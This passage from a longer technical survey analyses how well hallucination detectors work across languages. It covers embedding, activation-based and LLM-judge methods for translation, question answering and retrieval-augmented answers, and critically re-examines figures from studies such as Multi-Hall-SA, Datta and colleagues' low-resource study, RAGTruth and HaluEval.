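For Sinhala, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke introduced errors into correct English translations. They swapped one name for another, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, or switched the subject and object of a verb. They also had a translation model regenerate English sentences with high randomness. They then trained a classifier that reads the Sinhala source and the English translation together and labels each word. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.972 on artificial errors in sentences it had not seen, compared with 0.882 for LaBSE and 0.880 for log-probability. It was good at finding changed names and numbers.

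The classifier did use the source, because its AUROC fell to 0.54 when they gave it the wrong Sinhala sentence. But a second classifier that never saw any Sinhala, in training or in testing, still reached 0.850. The alterations must have left traces in the English, such as odd word choices, that a fluent hallucination would not have. LaBSE's 0.882 is only slightly higher than the score a detector can get from those traces alone.

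The classifier's value on real translations is uncertain. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the unaltered human translations in the test set. It flagged only 3.4% of the translations from the smaller NLLB-200 model, so all of those flags could be false alarms. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found that it tends to flag harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", because some of the training labels marked these as errors.

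Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, applied the idea to far more languages. They took questions about Wikipedia articles, with answers quoted word for word from the articles. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each answer to include false facts, dates or numbers, and most of the errors were subtle. This gave them 5,000 false answers in each of 215 languages, and they trained detectors for 30 European languages.

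They report accuracy for only two of the 30 languages. The detector labelled 89.6% of word pieces correctly in Danish and 89.5% in German, which suggests that having somewhat less text, as Danish does, does not necessarily reduce accuracy. The choice of base model made a much larger difference. A detector built on EuroBERT, a model for European languages, got 87.7% in Danish but only 68.4% in German, even though German has more text.

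Thoresen and Smart used their detectors to check answers from five language models. Depending on the model, the detectors flagged at least one word piece as unsupported in 1% to 7% of the English answers and 18% to 60% of the Icelandic ones. Models probably do hallucinate more in Icelandic, but a weaker detector would also raise the rate, and Thoresen and Smart warn of false positives in languages with less data. They say the detectors worked well on correct answers but give no false positive rate for Icelandic, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from more hallucination.

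### LLM judges lose accuracy too

Benkirane and colleagues tested LLMs from 2024, which are long out of date. In research from 2026, LLM judges still do worse outside English, although the studies mostly cover small or older models.

*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) presents a test that keeps the content the same and changes only the language. The South African government publishes information about its services in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts that appeared in both English and one of the other languages, then altered a date or period, an organisation, a number or a place in each. In one case, the time limit for claiming unemployment insurance changed from six months to two years. Each language has 1,750 true statements and 1,750 false ones. Bilingual annotators checked a sample and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.83.

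Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters judged the statements. In the basic test, they received only the statement, without a source, so the test measured whether they could recognise factual errors rather than hallucinations. In a second test, they also received up to five related facts from a knowledge base. The table gives F1 scores, with the four South African languages averaged.

| Judge | English | South African languages | English, with facts | South African languages, with facts |
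|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 63.5 | 82.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 72.3 | 54.8 | 76.8 | 64.6 |

Every judge did worse in the South African languages. The average drop ranged from about 9 points in isiXhosa to 16 in Sepedi. Ralethe and Buys report that the judges detected up to 23.6% fewer false statements than in English. Half of the statements are false, so a judge that called everything false would score 66.7. Without the extra facts, T0++ and Llama 3.1 scored below that.

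Supplying facts helped most where the judges were weakest. Ralethe and Buys report that the gap shrank by 59.4% on average, but the F1 scores imply a reduction of about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. They describe their retrieval as close to ideal, so a real search system would probably help less. The result is still encouraging for checking text against a source, where the judge is always given the relevant information.

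Most of the new mistakes were false statements that the judges accepted. On average, the judges missed 21.7% of the false statements they had caught in English, but wrongly rejected only 4.7% of the true statements they had accepted in English. They also detected wrong numbers more easily than wrong names. In the South African languages, Gemma 3 had an F1 of 83.1 on numbers and 68.3 on organisations and people. Digits look the same in Sepedi and English, which may explain part of the gap. A judge could therefore complement an embedding detector, which tends to miss changed numbers. But Ralethe and Buys tested no embedding detector, so their results can't show which method's performance would drop more in these languages.

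*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of LLM judges, describes earlier work that found similar leniency. Hada and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did when people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and languages with non-Latin scripts. Fu and Liu found in 2025 that LLM judges' verdicts were inconsistent across 25 languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3, and were least consistent in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

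Many researchers don't check their LLM judges in the languages that need it most. The same survey examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Ten relied on GPT models alone. Eight made no comparison with human or other trusted labels, and three of those eight covered low-resource languages. In one paper that did make a comparison, the judge scored dialogues in five languages, but researchers checked it against human ratings only in English. A judge checked only in English may fail in other languages, much as a threshold set on German may fail in Yoruba.

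*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested open and proprietary models by inserting one error into a correct answer or summary and asking the model to name its type: a wrong name, a wrong relation between things, or an invented statement. This is harder than noticing that an error exists. The models did best in English and worst in Hindi, which has far more text than Sepedi or Kashmiri. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since the human annotators also agreed less in Hindi (a kappa of 0.74) than in English (0.83).

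None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the judges of 2024. Today's best models may have closed much of the gap for languages such as Hindi or isiZulu. It is unclear whether they have done so for Manipuri or Kashmiri. A few hundred HalOmi pairs per language would be enough for a first answer, provided HalOmi's labels were not in the models' training data.

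### Translating into English first

If both encoders and judges work best in English, it makes sense to translate the text into English and check it there, which would require only an English encoder and an English threshold. To check a summary of a Sesotho document, a program would translate both the document and the summary, then compare the two English texts. To check a translation from Kashmiri into English, a second system would translate the Kashmiri source, and the program would compare the two English versions.

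Multi-Hall-SA has the same statements in each language, so its scores give a rough idea of how much translating into English could help. Gemma 3 had an F1 of 71.3 in Sepedi and 86.4 on the English versions. A perfect translation could therefore have added about 15 points, and a real one would add less.

There is little direct evidence about how much less. *"AGI" team at SHROOM-CAP* (2025) describes an entry in a shared task on detecting hallucinations in several languages. The team translated its non-English training data into English with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 and trained a detector on the result. The F1 scores for factual errors ranged from 0.257 to 0.600 across languages, and carefully selected multilingual data worked better. This counts against translation as a source of training data, but the team didn't test whether translating each text before checking it would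 help.

Better translation systems make a translate-first detector more plausible than it was in 2024. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate English question-and-answer data into French, Bengali and Amharic, and the researchers judged 96% of the translations they checked to be accurate. They could read the Bengali directly. For French and Amharic, they translated the text back into English and compared it with the original, which can hide errors that the second translation repairs. They also translated out of English, whereas a translate-first detector would need to translate into it.

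A translation error could make a faithful answer look wrong, for example by changing a name in the source, or hide a real hallucination by changing the answer to agree with the source. The risk is greatest in the languages where a detector most needs the help of translation. In HalOmi, 109 of the 152 selected translations from Manipuri into English contain invented words. The selection favoured bad translations, so the usual rate is lower, but a detector that relied on that translation model would often be checking answers against a source that itself contained hallucinations.

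## Question answering in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Burmese and Armenian

The best evidence that detectors can stay accurate in languages with less text comes from question answering rather than translation. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on factual and exam questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On the factual questions, the models gave far fewer right answers in Bengali than in English, but a detector that uses their activations told right answers from wrong ones almost as well as it did in English. This doesn't directly contradict the drop in HalOmi, because the study counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, none of its detectors compares an answer with a source, and only one uses embeddings.

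### The questions and the labels

Three of the five tasks test whether the model can recall the capital of a place, the country it lies in or its official language. Datta and colleagues took about 2,500 facts per task from a collection based on Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translate them. They judged about 90% of a sample of the translations to be correct. The other two tasks each have about 2,500 four-option exam questions, one in STEM subjects and the other in the humanities. These questions come from Global MMLU, a multilingual exam benchmark that has no Urdu version. The researchers tested two Mistral models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion.

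When asked in English or German for the capital of Irion County, Llama-70B correctly answers Mertzon. In Hindi it answers Albemarle, and in Bengali it answers Harbor Beach.

A program marks a recall answer as right if it contains the reference answer. This works less well outside English because names often have several spellings. Kingstown, the capital of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, has at least two in Bengali, and the program marked an answer wrong because its spelling differed from the reference. In a manual check of Llama-70B's answers, the program's marks matched the human reader's on 90% to 100% of the English answers, depending on the task, but on only 78% to 96% of the Bengali ones. Outside English, most of the disagreements were right answers that the program had marked wrong, so some of the measured fall in accuracy is due to spelling differences.

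### Semantic entropy with LaBSE

The embedding detector is a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers at temperature zero, a setting that removes randomness. This is the answer that the detector has to judge.
2. The model answers the same question 20 more times at a temperature of 1, which lets the answers vary.
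3. LaBSE turns each of the 20 answers into an embedding, and the program groups answers whose cosine similarity to each other exceeds 0.75.
4. The program adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group.
5. It computes the entropy over the groups, where P(Cₖ) is the probability of group k:

H = −Σ P(Cₖ) log P(Cₖ)

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example with five answers to a multiple-choice question: D, A, B, D and C. They form four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, giving an entropy of 1.92 bits. The model's token probabilities suggested complete certainty about D, but the right answer was B.

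The original method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, according to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Datta and colleagues instead use LaBSE's cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.75. The entropy will be too high if two spellings of Kingstown score below the threshold and are counted as different answers, and too low if two different towns score above it and are counted as the same answer. They chose the threshold after native speakers looked at examples, but they don't report how often the grouping was right in each language.

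The table gives the detector's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

| Task | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Country | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Official language | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| STEM | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |
| Humanities | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |

The detector is mediocre even in English. It does worse in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on most tasks, but not on questions about official languages. On the country questions, it does slightly worse in German than in the other three languages, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.

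### Low-resource for the models, but hardly for LaBSE

Datta and colleagues classify Bengali and Urdu as resource-poor, but LaBSE was trained on both and handles them far better than Kashmiri or Manipuri. The detector also compares answers only with other answers in the same language, so it doesn't need LaBSE to align Bengali with English. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the detector performs in languages the encoder wasn't trained on.

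The results for individual models also suggest that LaBSE isn't the main problem. On the country questions, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 in English to 0.64 in Urdu for Mistral-7B, but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 for Llama-70B. The encoder, threshold and questions were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the answers.

The original, entailment-based version of semantic entropy also has trouble with confident errors, so the encoder isn't the cause of this weakness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested that version on TruthfulQA, a set of English questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the scores overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58.

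### Accuracy fell further than detection

The detector behind the study's main finding is a small neural network that reads the generating model's last-layer activations at the first word piece of the answer. It uses no embeddings from an outside encoder. Datta and colleagues trained it on 80% of the answers for one task in one language and tested it on the rest. The table compares its results in English and Bengali, averaged over the four models. The last column shows the drop from English to Bengali relative to the margin over guessing.

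| Task | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali | Fall in AUROC | Fall in margin over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 6% | 17% |
| Country | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 2% | 6% |
| Official language | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1% | 3% |
| STEM | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 18% | 47% |
| Humanities | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 22% | 59% |

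On the three recall tasks, accuracy was 62% to 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but AUROC was only 1% to 6% lower. That loss is modest even when measured from 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing. Detection also held up fairly well in Urdu, where AUROC fell by 11% on capitals and 6% on countries but rose by 4% on official languages. This is good evidence that a model can be wrong most of the time in a language and still provide a usable signal of when it is right.

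The results differ on the exam questions. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%, so accuracy should be measured from 25%, just as AUROC is measured from 0.5. In Bengali, the margin of accuracy over 25% fell by 53% in STEM and 59% in the humanities, and the detector's margin over 0.5 fell by about as much.

Lucky guesses could explain most of this. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. At 61% accuracy, about a fifth of its right answers are lucky, and at 42% nearly half are. A lucky guess probably looks the same inside the model as an unlucky one, so a detector that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would have an AUROC of 0.89 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. That drop of 0.12 is close to the 0.14 that Datta and colleagues observed in STEM. The results for individual models also fit. On the Bengali STEM questions,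 Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 23% and its detector an AUROC of 0.52, while Llama-70B had 64% and 0.75. The recall tasks don't have this problem because a random guess at a capital is hardly ever right. The detectors' low exam scores may therefore reflect the multiple-choice format more than how well detection works in Bengali.

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is more stable because it is an easier task. A model has to choose among thousands of word pieces, whereas a detector only chooses between right and wrong. As evidence, they report that on the country questions, the entropy of Mistral-24B's first word piece rose from 0.30 in English to 1.05 in Urdu, while the entropy of the detector's output rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. This means the detector was about equally confident in both languages, but it may not have been equally accurate.

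It is also unclear how much of the detector's success comes from the model's uncertainty. The activations at the first word piece probably indicate which country the model is about to name. If answers naming some countries are right more often than answers naming others, a trained detector could learn that pattern without any signal of uncertainty. Testing the detector on countries missing from its training data would help separate the two explanations.

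### The ratio of the two drops

Datta and colleagues summarise the comparison in a measure called the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio (TPHR). For a language L,

TPHR(L) = log₁₀ ( |accuracy(English) − accuracy(L)| / |AUROC(English) − AUROC(L)| )

with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 100. A value of 0 means that accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points, and a value of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much. Many values for Bengali and Urdu on the recall tasks are above 1, which Datta and colleagues read as evidence of stable detection.

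Reporting the drop as a percentage of the original score makes detectors look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 50. A fall from 80 to 72 is 10% of the original score, but 27% of the detector's margin over guessing.

Very small changes in AUROC also produce very large ratios. For Mistral-24B on capitals in Bengali, accuracy fell by 51 points and AUROC changed by 1, so the ratio is 51 and TPHR is 1.71. When Datta and colleagues retrained this detector on 20 random splits of the data, its AUROC typically varied by two or three points. If AUROC had changed by 4 points instead of 1, the ratio would have been about 13.

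The formula uses absolute differences, so an improvement counts the same as a decline. In the Mistral-24B example, AUROC rose from 76 to 77. On the country questions in German, the average AUROC of the activation-based detector rose from 84 to 90 while accuracy fell by 27 points. This gives a ratio of 4.5, the same as if AUROC had fallen from 84 to 78. Datta and colleagues take the generally lower values for German to mean that accuracy and detection declined more evenly, but detection improved on this task.

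A detector can get the best possible result by performing equally poorly in both languages. For Llama-70B on humanities questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 55 in both English and Bengali. The ratio's denominator is therefore 0, which Datta and colleagues interpret as strong robustness, although 55 is barely better than guessing. Comparing each language's AUROC with the baseline of 50 is a better guide than the ratio.

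### Detectors trained only on English

The activation-based detector learned from about 2,000 labelled answers in each language and task. The study's two sampling methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, need no labels. SelfCheckGPT checks how well the wording of an answer matches that of the sampled answers. The table shows how much the labels matter in Bengali, again averaged over the four models.

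| Detector | Capitals | Country | Official language | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, trained on Bengali | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Activations, trained on all languages | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Activations, trained on English only | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy with LaBSE | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

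The activation-based detector is clearly the best when labelled Bengali answers are available, but without them it does worse than semantic entropy on all three recall tasks, and the same is true in Hindi and Urdu. Someone who has labelled answers only in English would therefore do better with LaBSE on questions like these. However, the embeddings add little over comparing wording, since SelfCheckGPT does better on capitals and equally well on official languages.

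The English-trained detector's AUROCs are too low for a new threshold to fix it. Datta and colleagues explain the failure with a hypothetical example in which each activation is a single number. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but a detector trained on English would get nearly every Urdu answer wrong. Its AUROC in this example would be close to 0, whereas the real averages in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are mostly between 0.53 and 0.67. This suggests that the pattern learned from English is mostly irrelevant in these languages rather than reversed.

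Such detectors transfer between languages better for some models than for others. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (*CrossHallu*, 2026) trained detectors on the internal signals of six models as they answered TruthfulQA questions in English, then tested the detectors on Arabic versions of the questions. For Phi-4-mini, a small multilingual model from Microsoft, the AUROC was 0.78, the same as when the detector was trained on Arabic. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, it was 0.43, compared with 0.79 after training on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the signals separately for each language, so a uniform shift between the languages can't explain Silma's result.

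In their experiments, changing the language of the training data lowered the AUROC more than changing the questions did, though the comparison is rough. On the Arabic TruthfulQA questions, the average AUROC over the six models was 0.75 for detectors trained on the same set in Arabic. It was 0.68 for detectors trained on HalluScore, a different set of Arabic questions, and 0.63 for detectors trained on TruthfulQA in English.

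*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports much better transfer to Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Singh made the Hinglish text by replacing some content words in Hindi passages and questions with English ones. Detectors trained on English answers from three models reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on Hinglish, and those trained on Hindi reached 0.94 to 0.99.

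The labels make these figures hard to trust. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. By this measure, Mistral-7B answered 60.9% of the English questions faithfully but fewer than 1% of the 2,242 Hindi ones, even though it was given the relevant passage. Datta and colleagues found that models often answer in English when the question is in another language, and they wrote their prompts to prevent this. A correct answer in English would share no words with a Hindi reference, so Singh's detectors may partly have learned to recognise the language of the answer.

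*MultiHaluDet* also tests Amharic, which has far less text than Bengali. Its detector combines activations from many layers of a model. With Mistral-7B on HaluEval, a set of questions with right and hallucinated answers, the AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic. The best competing detector fell much further, from 0.95 in English to 0.62 in Amharic. The Bengali and Amharic versions are machine translations of the English questions and answers, so the content hardly changes between languages, but the models did not write the answers. The paper also does not make clear whether the classifier was trained on English alone or on each language, which made a large difference in Datta and colleagues' results.

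### Burmese and Armenian answers checked by hand

In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) compared answers with reference answers in two ways. The first used the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Answers scoring above 0.75 counted as correct, those from 0.50 to 0.75 as partially correct, and those below 0.50 as hallucinated. The second used an NLI classifier, and the hallucination rate was the share of answers it labelled as contradicting the reference. Both methods need a reference answer, so neither tests whether comparing an output with its source can detect hallucinations.

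The Burmese test had 99 questions about mpox, and the two methods often disagreed. With a plain prompt, the small Southeast Asian model SeaLLM had a hallucination rate of 5% by the NLI measure, while Google's Gemini 2.5 had 11%. But SeaLLM's average similarity to the reference answers was 0.447, below the cut-off for hallucination, and Gemini's was 0.612. Across the 16 combinations of model and prompt, higher NLI hallucination rates went slightly with higher similarity (a correlation of about 0.34), even though answers with fewer contradictions should be closer to the references.

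Reading the answers showed that between 40% and 50% of SeaLLM's were very generic, which explains its low hallucination rate. Asked who is most at risk of catching mpox, for example, it replied that the people most at risk were diseases, symptoms and other disease contacts. The NLI classifier usually labels vague answers as neutral, so they count as non-hallucinated. The embedding similarity scores were a better warning, since SeaLLM's were the lowest of the four models. But they only showed that its answers differed from the references, and a vague answer isn't necessarily a hallucination.

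For Armenian, Trivedi and colleagues used 50 questions about short passages. The models answered each question once with the passage and once without it, and people marked the answers as true or false. The table compares these human judgements with the NLI labels. HyGPT is a model made for Armenian.

| Model | Passage given? | Average similarity | Labelled as contradictions | True answers among these | False answers labelled as entailed |
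|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | 0.427 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| HyGPT | yes | 0.606 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama 70B | no | 0.417 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 | no | 0.544 | 21 | 12 | 5 |
| HyGPT | no | 0.488 | 28 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 90 supposed contradictions, 34 were true answers. The table leaves out the answers Gemini gave when it had the passage because the published figures conflict. A hallucination rate of 30% implies 15 contradictions, but the paper lists 17 true answers among them.

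The similarity scores are harder to judge because Trivedi and colleagues give only averages for each model, which are not enough to calculate an AUROC against the human labels. The averages are not encouraging. When Gemini lost access to the passage, its NLI hallucination rate rose from 30% to 42%, but its average similarity to the reference answers also rose, from 0.458 to 0.544. The choice of encoder may partly explain this. Their Burmese encoder did not support Armenian, so they switched to multilingual BERT, which had done worse than LaBSE in OTTAWA's word matching.

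Some of the NLI mistakes were basic. For a question about where the 1980 Summer Olympics took place, the reference answer was "Tallinn", but the classifier labelled the reply "It was held in Tallinn" as a contradiction. The reply matched the reference but was misleading, because Moscow hosted the Games and Tallinn hosted only the sailing. In another case, the classifier labelled the model's answer of March 1945 as entailed, although the reference answer was March 1947.

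## Answers from retrieved documents: artificial errors and real ones

Many chatbots and search tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds a few relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. The model can still contradict the passages or add claims that aren't in them. A detector can compare each answer directly with its passages, so it doesn't need the reference answers that the Burmese and Armenian tests required.

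A researcher tried this in December 2025 on four sets of English text. At a threshold meant to catch 95% of hallucinations, the detector flagged none of the faithful answers in a set with artificial errors. But it flagged all the faithful answers in HaluEval, 87.7% in RAGTruth and 50% in WikiBio, three sets that the paper describes as real hallucinations. The paper concludes that embeddings can't tell real hallucinations from faithful answers. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the errors in the three sets are very different. RAGTruth is the only one of the three in which models made the mistakes on their own while writing from documents.

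### A threshold with guaranteed coverage

For an answer a and retrieved documents d₁, d₂ and so on, the embedding score is

score(a) = 1 − maxⱼ cos(a, dⱼ)

Only the closest document counts, so an answer that one document supports doesn't get a worse score for differing from the others. For the main results, the researcher took an equally weighted average of this score, a score from an NLI classifier, and a score based on individual tokens. The false positive rates above therefore don't measure cosine similarity alone.

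The researcher set the thresholds by conformal calibration, which starts from answers already known to be hallucinated. It scores them all and places the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of them. Suppose there are 19 known hallucinations and the threshold is the lowest of their scores. A new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a one in 20 chance of scoring lowest and getting through. In general, with n known hallucinations and a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

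k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 600 known hallucinations and α = 0.05, k is 30.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because it covers only the share of hallucinations that the detector catches and doesn't limit false alarms. It also requires new hallucinations to resemble the ones used for calibration, so a threshold calibrated on irrelevant answers doesn't guarantee how many answers with wrong dates the detector will catch.

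When the required coverage is high, the hallucinations that are hardest to detect set the threshold. If the lowest of the 19 scores is 0.04, perhaps because that answer differs from its source by one digit, the detector has to flag every faithful answer with a cosine below 0.96. This is true even if the other 18 hallucinations all score above 0.50.

The cause of a failure is easier to identify with this design than in the translation studies. The text is in English, so a lack of training data for the language can't explain the failure, and calibrating on the same kind of text removes most of the risk of a score shift. If the detector still flags most faithful answers, the scores of faithful answers overlap with those of at least the hardest hallucinations.

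### Where the hallucinations came from

The researcher created the artificial errors by swapping answers between questions in Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. A question about a bridge might get the name of a singer. Such an answer is unrelated to the retrieved documents, much as a fully detached translation is unrelated to its source text. The detector separated these answers perfectly from the faithful ones.

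HaluEval's false answers are much closer to the truth. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from Wikipedia. They gave ChatGPT each question with the relevant text and the right answer, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The false answer could contradict the text, rest on a misreading of the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the text doesn't support. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, using two styles of instruction, and then picked the more plausible one. In one example, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

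HaluEval, by Li and colleagues, has 10,000 such question-and-answer examples. The answers count as hallucinations because the source doesn't support them, but calling them "real" is misleading, since ChatGPT wrote them on request. HaluEval also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people checked for hallucinations, but these answer general requests and have no retrieved documents.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to ordinary use. It contains 17,790 responses from six language models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages for each question, summarised news articles, and wrote descriptions of restaurants and bars from business data and customer reviews. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably.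 The first two agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination in 91.8% of cases.

In one RAGTruth example, the passage gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for a 3D ultrasound scan, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer mixes up the two ranges and recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Most errors in RAGTruth's answers add unsupported information rather than contradict the passage, and Niu and colleagues count these additions as hallucinations even if they may be true. Embedding comparison is meant to detect hallucinations in this sense.

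The errors are also small compared with the text around them. RAGTruth's answers to questions average 119 words, and those with hallucinations average 1.7 marked passages.

The fourth set, from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), involves no retrieval. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages from memory about subjects from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Annotators checked the facts in all 1,908 sentences and judged 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely made up. In many passages, every sentence was made up. A detector can compare these passages with the real articles, but GPT-3 never received those articles, so the set tests whether a text is factually wrong rather than whether a model kept to its source.

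| Dataset | How the errors arose | Typical error | False positive rate at 95% target coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Researcher swapped answers between questions | Answer on another topic | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 wrote from memory | Several invented facts in one passage | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six models wrote from supplied text | One or two unsupported phrases | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote false answers on request | Wrong name or number | 100% |

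The false positive rate rises as the errors become smaller, which suggests that their size matters more than whether they are artificial. In translation, too, the way researchers induced errors changed which detector looked best. But four datasets are too few to confirm this, since they also differ in length, subject and the models that wrote the text.

### Comparing the results with guessing

A detector that flags 95% of answers at random catches 95% of hallucinations and has a false positive rate of 95%. The false positive rate of 87.7% on RAGTruth is only slightly better than guessing. It is also imprecise because the test included just 65 faithful responses, 57 of which were flagged. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 77.2% to 94.5%.

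Converting these rates to AUROC makes them easier to compare with earlier results. If the scores of faithful and hallucinated answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector actually caught 95% of hallucinations, the RAGTruth result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. The confidence interval runs from 0.51, roughly the level of guessing, to 0.74, about the best result for semantic entropy on English factual questions. The experiment therefore shows that the detector is unsuitable for catching nearly all hallucinations in RAGTruth, but its scores may still help distinguish hallucinated answers from faithful ones.

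By the same calculation, the 50% on WikiBio corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, not far below LaBSE's 0.917 on German–English translations. Flagging half of all faithful passages would still be impractical, but the paper is wrong to group this result with the failure on HaluEval. It also says that the direction of the scores is reversed on WikiBio, yet the averages it reports have the same direction in both sets it compares, so a reversal can't explain the difference.

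The detector did worse than guessing only on HaluEval. At a less demanding threshold, it caught 80.6% of the hallucinations but flagged 90.2% of the faithful answers, whereas random flagging at the same catch rate would have flagged 80.6% of them. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.38, so hallucinated answers tended to look closer to the documents than faithful ones did. If the errors were merely small, the scores would overlap and AUROC would move towards 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that the two groups also differ in some other way, such as length, because ChatGPT could make its false answers about five words longer than the right ones. Another embedding study got the opposite result on HaluEval.

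Some of the false alarms on RAGTruth may have been correct. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinated passages, so a detector that finds them scores worse. A newer version, RAGTruth++, has new labels from two independent annotators for 408 samples. But missing labels are unlikely to explain most of the December 2025 detector's false alarms. Even if 20 of the 57 flagged responses contained an unmarked hallucination, the detector would have wrongly flagged 37 of the other 45, or 82%.

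### Other encoders, NLI and an LLM judge

Better encoders also failed on HaluEval. The researcher tried text-embedding-3-large, a larger commercial encoder from OpenAI, and a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and scores their similarity. The cross-encoder failed even though it could compare "60" in the document directly with "70" in the answer. Reading the texts together is evidently not enough if the model is trained to recognise related texts rather than contradictions.

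NLI classifiers, which do learn to recognise contradictions, performed better, and an ensemble of them had a false positive rate of 57%. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.81 for NLI on HaluEval, which would be respectable in most of the studies described so far. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with that AUROC would flag about 66% of faithful answers at 95% coverage.

The best result came from an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It received the document and the answer and replied with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination". It wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers, and checking 200 answers cost about two cents. The paper treats this as proof that reasoning can solve a task that embeddings can't.

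However, the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, while the other detectors had a target of 95%. The judge gives one-word verdicts, so it has no threshold that could be lowered to catch more. If it had one, and its underlying scores followed the same bell curves, it would wrongly flag about 39% of faithful answers when catching 95% of hallucinations. That is still much better than the embedding detector's 100%, but the gap is far smaller than the comparison of 7% with 100% suggests.

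### Easier for trained detectors, equally hard for a judge

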